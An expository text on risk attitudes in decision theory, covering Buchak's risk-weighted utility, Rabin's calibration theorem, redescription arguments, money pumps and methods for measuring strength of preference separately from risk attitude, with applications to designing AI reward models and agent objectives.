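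Risk-weighted utility doesn't automatically fit Allais preferences either. Buchak (2017, *Replies to Commentators*) explains that the weighting function r must be convex and that the utility of $5 million relative to $1 million must fall within a range that depends on r. If r(p) = p² and $1 million has a utility of 1, that range is 1.21 to 2.99.

The two experiments that Buchak describes found the Allais preferences in a minority of subjects, although philosophers often attribute them to most people. In a 1968 study by MacCrimmon, about 40% of subjects made the Allais choices, though between 50% and 80% picked the argument for those choices as the more logical one. In a 2003 study by Oliver, which used health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 subjects showed the pattern. Of the seven who gave reasons for both choices, two gave reasons that suggest greater concern for bad outcomes, two seemed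 to be judging outcomes against a shifting reference point, and three combined the two. A designer can therefore expect some judges to make choices that no curved utility will fit, but can't assume that a risk function explains all of those judges' choices.

### Rabin's calibration argument

Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) gives a different reason to doubt that the curve of u explains people's caution. Rabin proved that a curve sharp enough to account for refusing small bets implies absurd caution about large ones. Buchak reports these examples, all of them coin flips:

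| A person who refuses | At wealth levels | Must also refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Lose $100 or gain $110 | Any | Lose $1,000 or gain any amount |
| Lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | Any | Lose $20,000 or gain any amount |
| Lose $100 or gain $105 | Below $350,000 | Lose $4,000 or gain $635,670, at a wealth of $340,000 |

A rough calculation shows why the first row causes a problem. Someone who refuses the bet gains less utility from an extra $110 than they would lose with $100. Because u is concave, an extra dollar must be worth less than 10/11 as much to them when they are $110 richer as when they are $100 poorer. These wealth levels are $210 apart, so every $210 of extra wealth reduces the worth of another dollar by at least one eleventh. After $21,000, a dollar is worth less than 1/13,000 of what it was. All possible gains are therefore worth, in total, at most 2,310 times as much as a dollar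 is worth now. Dollars become more valuable at the same rate as wealth falls, so losing $2,000 reduces utility by more than 3,000 times a dollar's current worth. No prize can make up for that loss, and Rabin's tighter calculation shows the same for a loss of $1,000.

A risk function avoids this result. If someone values money linearly and has r(p) = p², they refuse any coin flip in which the gain is less than three times the loss. They refuse to risk $100 for $110 at any level of wealth, but will risk $1,000 for $3,001. But they also refuse to risk $100 for $299, which Thoma and Weisberg consider extreme. If the concert-goer also values money linearly, an exponent of 1.776 means they would need a gain of about $242 to risk $100.

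Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, doubts that Rabin's theorem gives much support to Buchak's theory. The theorem assumes that a person who refuses a small bet would refuse it at every level of wealth, or at least over a wide range. This is reasonable for an economist who wants one curve for a whole market, but for one person at one time, it is a claim about what they now think they should do if they were much richer. Armendt might turn down a bet between losing $100 and gaining $110, but would accept it with another $100,000 in the bank, so the theorem's absurd conclusions don't follow. Armendt argues only that the case against a curved utility is weaker than it looks when applied to an individual, not that a curved utility is sufficient.

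There are two more reasons to be cautious about the theorem. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to theories that abandon expected utility, so the problem isn't confined to u. Rabin also suspected that people refuse small bets partly because of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Buchak's formula can't represent loss aversion because it has no reference point that separates gains from losses. A designer therefore can't tell from people's refusal of small bets which function should contain their caution.

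### What a single risk function requires

Armendt also questions whether one function r should cover every decision. Suppose one gamble is between gaining and losing 10 units of value, about the value of an unexpected $100, and another is between gaining and losing a billion units, where the loss is something like death by torture. If the probabilities are the same, Buchak's theory requires the same r for both. Armendt asks why it would be irrational to be more cautious about the torture. Expected utility is even stricter, since it allows only r(p) = p, but the question matters more to a designer who has to estimate r, because an exponent fitted to choices about concert tickets may be a poor guide to how cautious people want an agent to be with their health.

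The theory also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. In expected utility theory, we can replace any part of a lottery with its average utility and the total stays the same. Thoma and Weisberg show that this fails with a risk function. For example, with r(p) = p², a lottery with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2 is worth (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. Suppose we instead treat the outcomes worth 0 and 1 as a single outcome. An even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 1/4 on its own, and if we put that number into the larger lottery, the total falls to 4/9.

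This can easily happen with a learned reward. Suppose an AI system gives one of two answers. A third of the time it gives the first, which leads to a result worth 2. Otherwise it gives the second, which leads to a result worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. Raters who share this risk function and judge the second answer by itself will score it at 1/4. A designer who then applies the same function across the system's answers will value the whole arrangement at 4/9, although the raters would value it at 5/9. The second answer would need a score of 3/8 to give the right total. The reward accounts for chance in an answer's consequences, and the objective accounts for chance in which answer is given, so the designer has not double-counted in the sense defined earlier. The result is still too cautious, because a risk function has to be applied once, to the probabilities of the final outcomes.

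Thoma and Weisberg use this feature to challenge Buchak's treatment of the Allais choices. A million dollars is itself a gamble, since the person may still fall ill or lose the money, so they replace each prize with a bell curve centred on its value, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², A is then worth 0.887 and B 0.900, so B ranks higher under the theory and the Allais pattern disappears. They find no exponent between 1 and 10 that restores it.

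Buchak agrees that the formula applies only to outcomes that people value for their own sake, but disputes the use of bell curves. A million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely without ruling them out, so the distribution is lopsided, and the pattern can return with such distributions. Buchak also argues that people answering the question treat the million as certain, as they are told to in the thought experiment. This is a fair defence of the theory as an account of their reasoning, but it doesn't help a designer whose reward model scores intermediate results such as money earned, tasks completed or advice given.

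### Moving the gamble into the outcome

The Allais choices contradict expected utility only if "nothing" is the same outcome in every lottery. One could argue that it isn't, because people would regret getting nothing after giving up a certain million, but would feel little regret if they had expected nothing all along. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists therefore describe the bad outcome in B as "nothing, and regret". Its utility can then be lower than that of plain "nothing", which removes the contradiction.

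Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, generalizes this strategy to every set of preferences that Buchak's theory allows. A blog post by Pettigrew, *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, gives the steps:

1. Rearrange Buchak's formula so that each outcome has its own term. The weight on an outcome is r of the chance of doing at least that well, minus r of the chance of doing better.
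2. Divide that weight by the outcome's probability p, and write the result as s. The outcome now contributes p × s × v to the total.
3. Group the terms as (p × s) × v, and this is Buchak's theory, with a reweighted probability and an ordinary value.
4. Group them as p × (s × v), and it is expected utility, with an ordinary probability and a new utility, s × v, for that outcome as a result of that lottery.

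The total is the same either way, so no choice between lotteries can show which grouping is correct. Here are the numbers for lottery B, with r(p) = p². The last two columns repeat the calculation after subtracting 1 from every value:

| Outcome of B | p | s | v | s × v | v − 1 | s × (v − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.99 |
| $1 million | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1 | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
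| $5 million | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |

The plain average of s × v is 0.9901, exactly the risk-weighted value of B.

Pettigrew prefers the new grouping, even though it changes no choices, because he thinks the value of an option should be an estimate of how well it will turn out, and that averages make better estimates. Suppose one bet pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays 100 if it lands tails. Someone with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25, while an expected utility maximizer values each at 50. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays 0, so the squared errors add up to 6,250 for the valuations of 25 and 5,000 for the valuations of 50. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that the value of an option is a judgment of how well it serves a person's aims and need not be a forecast. Someone who gives more weight to bad results will also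 care more about errors in valuing them.

Buchak's main objection to redescription is a dilemma. If each outcome counts as a different outcome in each lottery and can have any utility, then expected utility is compatible with any preferences, and observing one choice would tell us nothing about the next. But if we restrict the utilities enough to avoid this, Buchak argued, we can't assign them consistently. One attempt failed when two outcomes in a lottery were equally good, because either could be ranked first and each order produced different utilities.

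Pettigrew avoided this by combining equally good outcomes before calculating s. The utilities are also tightly restricted, since v, r and the probabilities fix each one. Buchak accepts that this solves the problem of consistency, but objects that the zero of v is arbitrary, so subtracting 1 from every value should make no difference. But in the table, it changes the order of the redescribed outcomes. Before the subtraction, getting $1 million from B ranks above getting $5 million from B, and afterwards it ranks below. Both versions lead to the same choices, so we can't use either order to work out what the person really prefers.

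Buchak's book had already objected to redescription in general because it attaches utility to a mixture of ends and means. Pettigrew answers that people already care about how an outcome comes about. For example, killing a prisoner oneself may be worse than having someone else kill the same prisoner. This is a good reason to let utility depend on more than the bare result, but it doesn't show that s × v measures anything a person would recognize as a preference. That matters to a designer, who can't ask raters to report numbers whose order depends on an arbitrary zero.

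### Desires about chances

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) offer a version of the idea with a clearer psychological meaning in *What is Risk Aversion?*. Buchak describes the risk function as a measure of how a person pursues their aims, rather than as a belief or a desire. Stefánsson and Bradley find this hard to accept, because risk-averse people try to change the world to suit their attitude, for example by hedging their bets and refusing some gambles. Their paper treats risk aversion as a desire about how chances are distributed.

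Stefánsson and Bradley build on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which people assign desirability to propositions. They add propositions about chances, such as "the chance of getting $100 is 0.5", and let people value these separately from the money. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is the special case in which the desirability of a chance is proportional to its size. This amounts to assuming that once someone knows whether they have won, they no longer care what their chance was. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that rationality doesn't require this. One person can also have different attitudes to the chances of different goods, so a professional gambler may be neutral about money and very careful about health. The theory therefore allows for the extra caution about torture that Armendt asked about, but it requires measuring many more curves.

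We can't simply relabel a convex r as a desire, though. A $10 bet on heads could use a fair coin or a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Most people prefer the fair coin. Buchak's formula gives both bets the same value, since the probability of winning is one half in each case. If people instead desired chances according to p², with certainty worth 1, the fair coin's definite 50% chance would be worth 0.25. The trick coin offers either no chance or certainty, worth 0.5 on average, so they would prefer the trick coin.

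Stefánsson and Bradley's solution is that the desirability of both money and chances rises less and less steeply, but at different rates. They apply it to Kahneman and Tversky's data on how much cash people find as good as a chance of winning $100:

| Chance of $100 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median cash equivalent | $14 | $25 | $36 | $52 | $78 |

If people value money linearly in this range, r is above p at 5% and below it at 50%, 75% and 95%, so no convex function fits. If they don't, these figures can't separate the curve for money from the curve for chances. A designer needs experiments that vary outcomes and probabilities independently before relying on any shape, including the concert-goer's power curve.

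### What the reward model would have to see

If either form of redescription is right, risk aversion of the Allais kind can be part of the reward, and the objective can be a plain average. But the reward then has to take the chances as an input. For the concert-goer with r(p) = p^1.776, Pettigrew's method gives these scores for the same front-row seat:

| Chance of the front row when the agent decided to wait | Score the seat needs |
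|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.80 |

Multiplying each score by its chance gives r(p). At 75%, for example, 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, the value of the balcony seat. A reward model whose only input is the ticket the agent bought must give the same seat the same score every time, so it can't represent these preferences, however much data it is trained on.

A reward model that scores only outcomes can represent risk aversion if people's choices satisfy the independence axiom. In that case, u(Middle) = 0.75 is correct in every lottery, and the model doesn't need the odds as input. This fails for choice patterns like Allais's, where the value of an outcome depends on what else could have happened.

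One remedy is to have people judge the whole option with its chances stated, such as "wait for a returned ticket, with a 75% chance of getting one", and to train the reward model on such descriptions. The score is then the value of the whole lottery. The designer should use it directly, because applying a risk function to those chances again would count them twice.

This works less well for chance in the system's own answers. The relevant probabilities are then how likely the system is to give each answer, and training changes them, so the same answer would need a different score after every update. Here it is probably more practical to score the final outcomes on v and put the risk function in the objective, which can use the system's current probabilities.

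### Money pumps and changes of plan

The usual objection to weighted probabilities is that a person who uses them can be exploited. Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, traces the problem to violations of the sure-thing principle. According to this principle, if two options have the same results when some event occurs, a preference between them should depend only on what happens when the event doesn't occur.

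In an example based on the Allais lotteries, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. Lottery A pays $1 million on every ticket. Lottery B pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 89, $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 and nothing on ticket 100. Lottery B+ is B plus a small bonus worth 0.005 on every ticket. With r(p) = p², B+ is worth 0.9951 and A is worth 1, so the person chooses A.

They then learn whether their ticket is among the first 89. If it is, B+ gives them 1.005 and A gives them 1. If it isn't, B+ gives them a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, worth about 1.66, while A still gives them 1. Either way, they now prefer B+ and will pay a bookmaker a fee worth 0.002 to switch. They end up with B+ minus the fee, although they could have had B+ for free at the start. An expected utility maximizer never gets into this position.

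Whether this happens depends on how the person plans. A naive chooser always takes the next step of whichever plan looks best at the moment, and pays the fee. A sophisticated chooser predicts their own later choices, including the switch to B+ after hearing the news, so they see a choice between A without the news and B+ with it. They prefer A, and would pay up to 0.0049 not to be told. A resolute chooser decides on A and sticks to it whatever the news is, so they pay nothing.

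Buchak agrees that naive choice is irrational here. Sophisticated choosers are a harder case, because they pay to avoid free information when they could have listened and kept A anyway. Buchak replies that this better plan isn't available to them, because they can't choose all of it at any single time. Briggs objects that they could perform every step. Buchak compares a person at different times to different players in a game, who can all act rationally and still reach a result that is worse for all of them. Someone who thinks that a person should answer for their whole life can choose resolutely instead. Buchak concedes that one can't accept weighted probabilities, sophisticated choice and the view that dominated plans are irrational all at once.

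A related argument is that weighting probabilities can lead someone to accept a sure loss on bets made at the same time. Suppose a risk-seeking person has r(p) = √p. A bet that pays 1 if a coin lands heads is worth 0.71 to them, and so is a bet that pays 1 if the same coin flip lands tails. If they paid 0.70 for each, they would spend 1.40 to receive 1 for certain. Buchak answers that the value of each bet depends on what else the person holds. Once they hold the bet on heads, adding the bet on tails only raises the value of their holdings from 0.71 to 1, so it is worth 0.29 and they refuse to pay 0.70. This protects them only if they evaluate everything they hold together, which raises the question of how broadly to group choices when judging risk, along with the related arguments from repeated choices.

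These replies are easier to apply to an AI agent than to a person, because a designer can choose how the agent plans. An agent that recalculates its best option at every step, using the same risk function and only the remaining chances, is a naive chooser and can be exploited by the bookmaker's trick. An agent trained on complete plans can learn to be resolute, but it must then refuse B+ even when applying its risk function afresh would favour B+. A user watching it could reasonably mistake this for an error. If the agent instead maximizes the plain average of u, the plan that is best at the start remains best after any news, and the designer can score each stage separately. For an agent that makes long sequences of decisions, this is a good reason to begin with a curved utility and add a risk function only if the people it serves show Allais-type preferences in choices like the ones it will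 make.

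## Measuring strength of preference and risk attitude separately

So far we have assigned the concert-goer two numbers, v(Middle) = 0.60 and u(Middle) = 0.75. With real people, a designer has to find both by asking questions or watching what they do.

### Comparing differences with gambles

The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Elicit v by asking about differences between certain outcomes. For example, ask what sum would make the move up from $1,000 as big an improvement as the move from $500 to $1,000. If the answer is $1,700, ask the same question about the move up from $1,700. Each move covers the same distance on v.
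2. Elicit u over the same outcomes by asking for the certainty equivalents of lotteries, and choose the curve whose average reproduces the answers.
3. Plot u against v and see how far the result departs from a straight line.

Dyer and Sarin give a shorter version that needs only one coin flip. Suppose a person says that going from $0 to $400 is as big an improvement as going from $400 to $1,000. This makes $400 the "equal difference point". The same person finds $300 for certain as good as a coin flip between $0 and $1,000. The flip pays $500 on average, so the person would give up $200 to avoid it. The first $100 of that, from $500 down to $400, reflects the falling value of extra dollars. The remaining $100 is the relative risk premium.

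If the certainty equivalent had been $450, the person would still count as risk-averse by the textbook definition, since $450 is below the average. But they would be relatively risk-seeking, because they would accept more risk than their strength of preference alone would justify.

To define the relative risk attitude at every point, Dyer and Sarin start from the usual measure of how sharply a curve bends, c(u) = −u″/u′, where u′ is the slope and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Let g be the curve we get by plotting u against v, so that u = g(v). Differentiating once gives u′ = g′v′, and differentiating again gives u″ = g′v″ + g″(v′)². Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign gives

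c(u) = c(v) + v′ × c(g)

The term c(g) is the relative risk attitude. It is positive for someone who is relatively risk-averse, zero for someone who is relatively risk-neutral and negative for someone who is relatively risk-seeking. For the concert-goer's power curve, c(g) = 0.437/v, which is 0.73 at the balcony seat and falls as outcomes improve. For the exponential curve through the same point, c(g) is 1.36 everywhere.

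Strength of preference, v, is harder to measure. Dyer and Sarin consider using lottery questions for this too, but that assumes v and u are the same, and the designer is trying to find out whether they are. Willingness to pay brings in a second good, money, and works only if the value of a change in one good doesn't depend on how much of the other the person has. That leaves introspection, which means asking people to compare differences in value directly.

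Some outcomes, such as the appearance of a car, are hard to put into lottery questions. Dyer and Sarin suggest measuring both u and v for something easier, such as the car's cost, working out g from these, and applying it to v for appearance. This relies on their conjecture that a person's relative risk attitude is the same for every attribute.

### Marginal utility as one input to risk attitude

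Economists commonly hold that expected utility can't separate strength of preference from risk attitude, because it has only one utility curve. Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue in *What's in a u?* that it can. On their account, marginal utility, the value of one more dollar, affects risk attitude but doesn't determine it.

Their argument is a thought experiment about a second good, which they call a yardstick. Let f(m) be the amount of the yardstick that a person finds exactly as good as m dollars. Alaoui and Penta make three assumptions:

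- When nothing is uncertain, the person ranks combinations of m dollars and y units of the yardstick by f(m) + y.
- The amount of the yardstick that the person has makes no difference to which money gambles they prefer.
- The person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

The first and third assumptions imply that utility has the form g(f(m) + y) for some increasing curve g. By the second, adding a constant inside g never changes a choice between money gambles. Only a straight line and exponential curves have this property, so

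u(m) = g(f(m)), with g(x) = (1 − exp(−αx))/α, or g(x) = x if α = 0

The person's choices without risk determine f, and their choices between gambles then determine α, which Alaoui and Penta call the "pure risk" parameter. Two people can value money the same way but accept different gambles because their α differs. A firm that maximizes profit values every dollar equally, so its f is a straight line, but it can still be risk-averse and buy insurance.

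In Dyer and Sarin's terms, this is the case in which f plays the part of v and the relative risk attitude is constant:

c(u) = c(f) + f′ × α

The concert-goer was an example. Their utility was exponential in the combined dollar value of their ticket and their money, with money as the yardstick and α = 0.0136. If the model is right, a designer can learn f from riskless prices and needs only one more number to turn those prices into utilities.

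A suitable yardstick for strength of preference is hard to find. Money is unsuitable for people who value extra dollars less as they get richer. Alaoui and Penta propose two tests for a substitute. Adding the same amount of it to both options must never reverse a choice between options without risk, and changing the amount of the substitute must never reverse a choice between gambles over the good of interest. One candidate, which they have not yet tried with participants, is the fraction of a large group of anonymous strangers who are each given a token.

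In their model, a risk attitude measured in one area may not carry over to another. Suppose a rich racing driver buys insurance and diversifies investments, but takes great risks on the track. If each extra dollar is worth nearly the same to the driver, the caution about money must come from α. The same α applies on the track, so the driver must value each further racing success more than the last, by enough to outweigh that caution. To predict the driver's choices in a new area, we would need α and a new measurement of f for that area.

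### What the experiments found

In a 1985 experiment, researchers compared the functions u and v in 29 cases and found that they were the same in only three. Ten cases showed relative risk aversion, which leaves 16 with relative risk seeking or some mixed pattern. The same person's relative risk attitude also differed between attributes.

This counts against Dyer and Sarin's shortcut, which transfers g from one attribute to another. It may also be a problem for using a single α. A difference in units between two attributes can change the size of c(g) but not its sign, so it can't explain why someone would be relatively risk-averse about one attribute and relatively risk-seeking about another.

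Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, reached a different result. They interviewed 47 economics students in France, using hypothetical sums in French francs (FF), each worth about $0.17 at the time. Their first method, the tradeoff method, measures utility from gambles without having to know how people weight probabilities:

1. Offer a one-third chance of FF 5,000 and otherwise FF 2,000. Find the amount t₁ at which the student is indifferent between this and a one-third chance of t₁ and otherwise FF 1,000.
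2. Replace FF 5,000 with t₁ and find the next amount, t₂, in the same way. Continue to t₆.

Suppose the student gives the one-third chance a weight of w. Indifference in the first step means that w times the utility gained from FF 5,000 to t₁ equals (1 − w) times the utility lost from FF 2,000 to FF 1,000. In every later step, w and the utility loss are the same, so the utility gain must be the same too. The amounts are therefore equally spaced in utility whatever w is.

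The second method involved no gambles. Students named the amount s₂ that made the move from t₁ to s₂ as big an improvement as the move from FF 5,000 to t₁, and continued in the same way to s₆. If utility from gambles matches strength of preference, the two columns below should agree:

| Utility | Average amount from gambles (FF) | Average amount from strength of preference (FF) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
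| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 (taken from the gambles) |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Because the students might have used the same rule of thumb for both tasks, Abdellaoui and colleagues also asked 34 of them for certainty equivalents. For a gamble with a one-third chance of t₆ and a two-thirds chance of FF 5,000, the average answer was FF 10,011. Under expected utility, this amount should have a utility of one third. The first method assigned that utility to FF 11,002, and the difference was again not significant. When the chance of t₆ was two thirds, the average answer was FF 13,329, which should have had a utility of two thirds. The first method assigned that utility to FF 18,023, a highly significant difference.

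Expected utility can't explain both answers. Abdellaoui and colleagues then used a weighting curve from earlier studies, in which a one-third chance counts as about one third but a two-thirds chance counts as only 0.51. The second answer should then have a utility of 0.51, which corresponds to about FF 14,500. The remaining gap was not significant. After this correction, all four measurements gave about the same curve. This supports our earlier assumption that the value scale in a rank-dependent theory such as Buchak's can match how strongly people say they prefer things.

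The support is limited. Every amount in the right-hand column from s₂ upwards is higher than its counterpart, by 12% at the top, and answers varied so much between students that the test could easily have missed a real difference. Abdellaoui and colleagues suspect that the students gave too much weight to the first step because every question repeated it. All the sums were gains, so the correction removed probability weighting but did not address loss aversion. The weighting curve was also an average from other people, and the data were too noisy to confirm the agreement for individual students.

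### Why both results can be true

One explanation is the way researchers calculate u. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of u and v assumed expected utility, so any weighting of probabilities ended up in u. Suppose a person's scale for gambles is exactly v, but they treat a two-thirds chance as 0.51 and a one-third chance as one third. A researcher who assumes expected utility will conclude that this person is relatively risk-averse if the questions use two-thirds chances, but will find no relative risk attitude if they use one-third chances. People also tend to give very small chances too much weight, so questions about 5% chances could make the same person look relatively risk-seeking.

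Noise could also explain why the two curves differ. A person's answers vary, so two curves estimated from them will rarely match even if the underlying curves are identical. Averaging over 47 people removes much of this variation, but it can also hide real differences that go in opposite directions.

In *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, Wakker (1994) argued for a single scale of utility with a separate attitude to probability. He compared utility to mass, which became central to physics only once different ways of measuring it gave the same result. He wrote that the approach with two scales, u and v, had lost favour by then, partly because measurement error and distorted probabilities could explain the differences between them, and partly because v might not be observable. But he admitted that rank-dependent theories did not yet have convincing empirical support,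 and he disliked that their decision weights can change suddenly when a small change in one outcome moves it past another in the ranking.

We can roughly compare Alaoui and Penta's model with the French averages. If we treat the first method's scale as f, an exponential g can explain the average answer for the two-thirds chance. The same g predicts a certainty equivalent of about FF 8,300 for the one-third chance, but the students' average was FF 10,011. At least for these averages, a g that fits the larger chance therefore overstates the students' caution about the smaller one. The model may still fit individuals, and a designer who wants an agent to satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms may prefer it despite the mismatch.

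Both results imply that a plain average of a reward learned from riskless judgments will leave out some of people's attitude to risk, but they imply different corrections. If u is a different scale, the designer should transform the scores before averaging, probably with a separate curve for each person and kind of outcome. If Abdellaoui and colleagues are right, the scores are already on the correct scale, and the designer should weight the probabilities instead. That correction would be close to zero for one-third chances and substantial for two-thirds chances. No power function p^m fits both, since it would need m = 1 at one third and m = 1.66 at two thirds.

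A designer might also regard probability weighting as a mistake that people would want an agent to avoid, in which case averaging v is right after all. The experiments can't settle whether people would want this, because they measure how people choose, not which of their choices they would endorse.

### Questions that can't tell the two apart

Suppose the designer knows v and wants to find out whether to apply a curve to v or to the probabilities. They ask the concert-goer hundreds of questions about gambles with one prize, such as "a 40% chance of the front row, otherwise no ticket" and "a 70% chance of the balcony, otherwise no ticket". If both curves are power functions, none of the answers will help the designer decide between them.

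The bent scale values a chance p of a prize v at p × v^0.563, and the weighted version values it at p^1.776 × v. Raising the first value to the power 1.776 gives the second, because 0.563 × 1.776 = 1 apart from rounding. Raising positive numbers to the same positive power preserves their order, so both versions rank all such gambles identically, including certain prizes.

This can lead to double-counting. One team could fit the bent scale to the answers and build it into the reward, while another fits the risk function to the same answers and builds it into the objective. Each team's model would fit perfectly, but together they would produce the agent that turns down an 80% chance of the front row. Estimating both exponents at once doesn't solve the problem, because any pair with the same ratio fits equally well. For example, p^1.33 × v^0.75 gives the same ranking.

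To separate the two versions, the designer needs a lottery with at least two different outcomes above Worst. Suppose each of the three outcomes has a probability of one third. The bent scale gives an average of (0 + 0.75 + 1)/3 = 0.583, and converting this back to the v scale gives a certainty equivalent of 0.583^1.776 = 0.38. With weighted probabilities, there is a two-thirds chance of at least the balcony and a one-third chance of going on to the front row, so the certainty equivalent is

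(2/3)^1.776 × 0.60 + (1/3)^1.776 × 0.40 = 0.35

No ticket has a value of exactly 0.38 or 0.35, so in practice the designer would ask what chance of the front row, with nothing otherwise, is as good as the lottery:

| Lottery | Certainty equivalent on v: bent scale | Certainty equivalent on v: weighted probabilities | Equally good chance of Best: bent scale | Equally good chance of Best: weighted probabilities |
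|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each on Worst, Middle and Best | 0.38 | 0.35 | 58% | 55% |
| Coin flip between Middle and Best | 0.79 | 0.72 | 88% | 83% |

The coin flip separates the two versions better. If the designer offers a choice between the flip and an 85% chance of the front row, someone with the bent scale takes the flip and someone with weighted probabilities takes the 85% chance. The gap is still only about five percentage points, which noise in one person's answers could easily hide. The designer will need to repeat the question in different forms or pool answers from people who seem to choose similarly.

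The tradeoff method also avoids the problem, by keeping the probability fixed while the outcomes change. Once it has produced the utility scale, further questions that vary the probability reveal the weights.

*Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* suggests that designers often don't need to add loss aversion as well, at least for modest laboratory gambles. When an experimenter described a payment as an initial sum followed by a loss, the vast majority of participants behaved as though they evaluated the net amount. The data gave more support to rank-dependent utility than to cumulative prospect theory, which adds loss aversion, and in many cases even plain expected utility did better than cumulative prospect theory.

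### Inferring risk attitude from behaviour

A designer could watch people act instead of asking them questions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain a person's behaviour. Most versions assume that the person maximizes average reward, so caution can distort the inferred reward, as in the robot simulation. Risk-sensitive versions also estimate the person's risk attitude from the same behaviour.

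*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) models a person as learning from surprises, the differences between how well a step went and how well they expected it to go. A curve transforms each surprise before the person learns from it. The curve has a reference point that separates gains from losses, and its parameters control how strongly the person reacts to each. The algorithm starts with a guess at these parameters, predicts how a person with them would behave, and adjusts them to reduce the mismatch with the observed behaviour. One test case is a passenger deciding how to respond to changing ride-sharing prices, with rewards and probabilities built from a company's data on prices and travel times.

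More than one risk attitude may fit the same behaviour well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, studied this problem for a person who maximizes the expected utility of the total reward collected during a task. They assumed the reward was known and asked what behaviour reveals about the utility function. If the known reward is on the v scale, this function is Dyer and Sarin's g.

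In the concert ticket example, each choice we observe only puts a bound on u(Middle). If someone waits for a front-row ticket when the chance is 80%, u(Middle) is at most 0.80. If they buy the balcony seat when the chance is 70%, it is at least 0.70. Values of 0.72 and 0.78 both fit these choices, but at 75% the first implies waiting and the second implies buying.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can both explain a person's behaviour perfectly in one environment but have no optimal plan in common in another, even if the second environment differs only in its probabilities or only in its rewards. An agent that uses the wrong function to imitate the person can also do much worse by the person's own standard. But if we could see all the optimal plans in every environment of a given size, only one utility function would fit them.

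Nobody could collect that much data, but the proof shows the value of varying the choices offered. If people never made mistakes, watching someone turn down the same 70% chance a thousand times would add nothing after the first. A few choices at 72%, 75% and 78% would narrow the range much more.

Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point in a five-step game with monetary rewards. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already collected. Someone with constant absolute risk aversion over their total winnings wouldn't do this. If the answers weren't mistakes, an exponential utility curve over money doesn't fit most of this small group.

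Behaviour has two other limits as evidence. Lazzati and Metelli assume expected utility, so their method would put any weighting of probabilities into the utility function, as the older comparisons of u and v did. Their participants also knew all the odds, whereas outside a laboratory we may see someone wait for a front-row ticket without knowing whether they thought the chance was 60% or 95%.

### Which answers to trust

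Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend against learning risk attitudes from hypothetical lotteries, and prefer simple self-reports and records of what people actually did. They cite a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which people were more cautious with real payoffs than with imagined ones. Raising the stakes made people more cautious only when the payoffs were real. In a later review, Holt and Laury found that different ways of asking give different estimates of risk aversion, and even rank the same two people differently.

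The main evidence for self-reports is a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues. A general question about willingness to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's overall tendency, and self-reports also predicted choices in experiments with real payoffs. Answers about different areas of life, such as health, driving and money, correlated at about 0.5.

Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and assigning them to one of five classes. A travel assistant might get users in the most cautious class to the airport six hours before an international flight and those in the least cautious class one hour before. It could then adjust to what each user does, without applying those adjustments to other areas such as health.

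Abdellaoui and colleagues, however, cite two literature surveys and conclude that real and hypothetical choices don't differ much when the choices are simple. They suggest that Holt and Laury's result may be partly due to presenting real and hypothetical choices side by side. They also point out that experimenters can rarely use real payoffs to measure the curvature of utility, because utility is nearly linear for small sums and the sums large enough to reveal its curvature are too large to pay out. The evidence on self-reports is also mixed. Dohmen and colleagues found that self-reports predict choices between lotteries, while Holt and Laury's review found little evidence that lottery choices explain self-reported risk-taking.

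Alaoui and Penta object that we don't know what a general question about risk measures. The answer could reflect α, or the person's overall caution in whichever area they thought of, or an average over several areas. They see a use for asking about many areas. If differences in how people value particular goods are independent of one another, they tend to cancel out over a long enough list of areas, and average risk aversion then ranks people by α. They would prefer to base this average on choices between lotteries in each area.

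The same ambiguity affects observed behaviour. Someone who arrives at the airport six hours early may hate the risk of missing the flight, or may just not mind waiting. An assistant can copy the habit without knowing the reason, but a designer deciding whether the reward already contains the person's caution needs to know it. Neither the habit nor a rating of 7 out of 10 gives a value for v or u.

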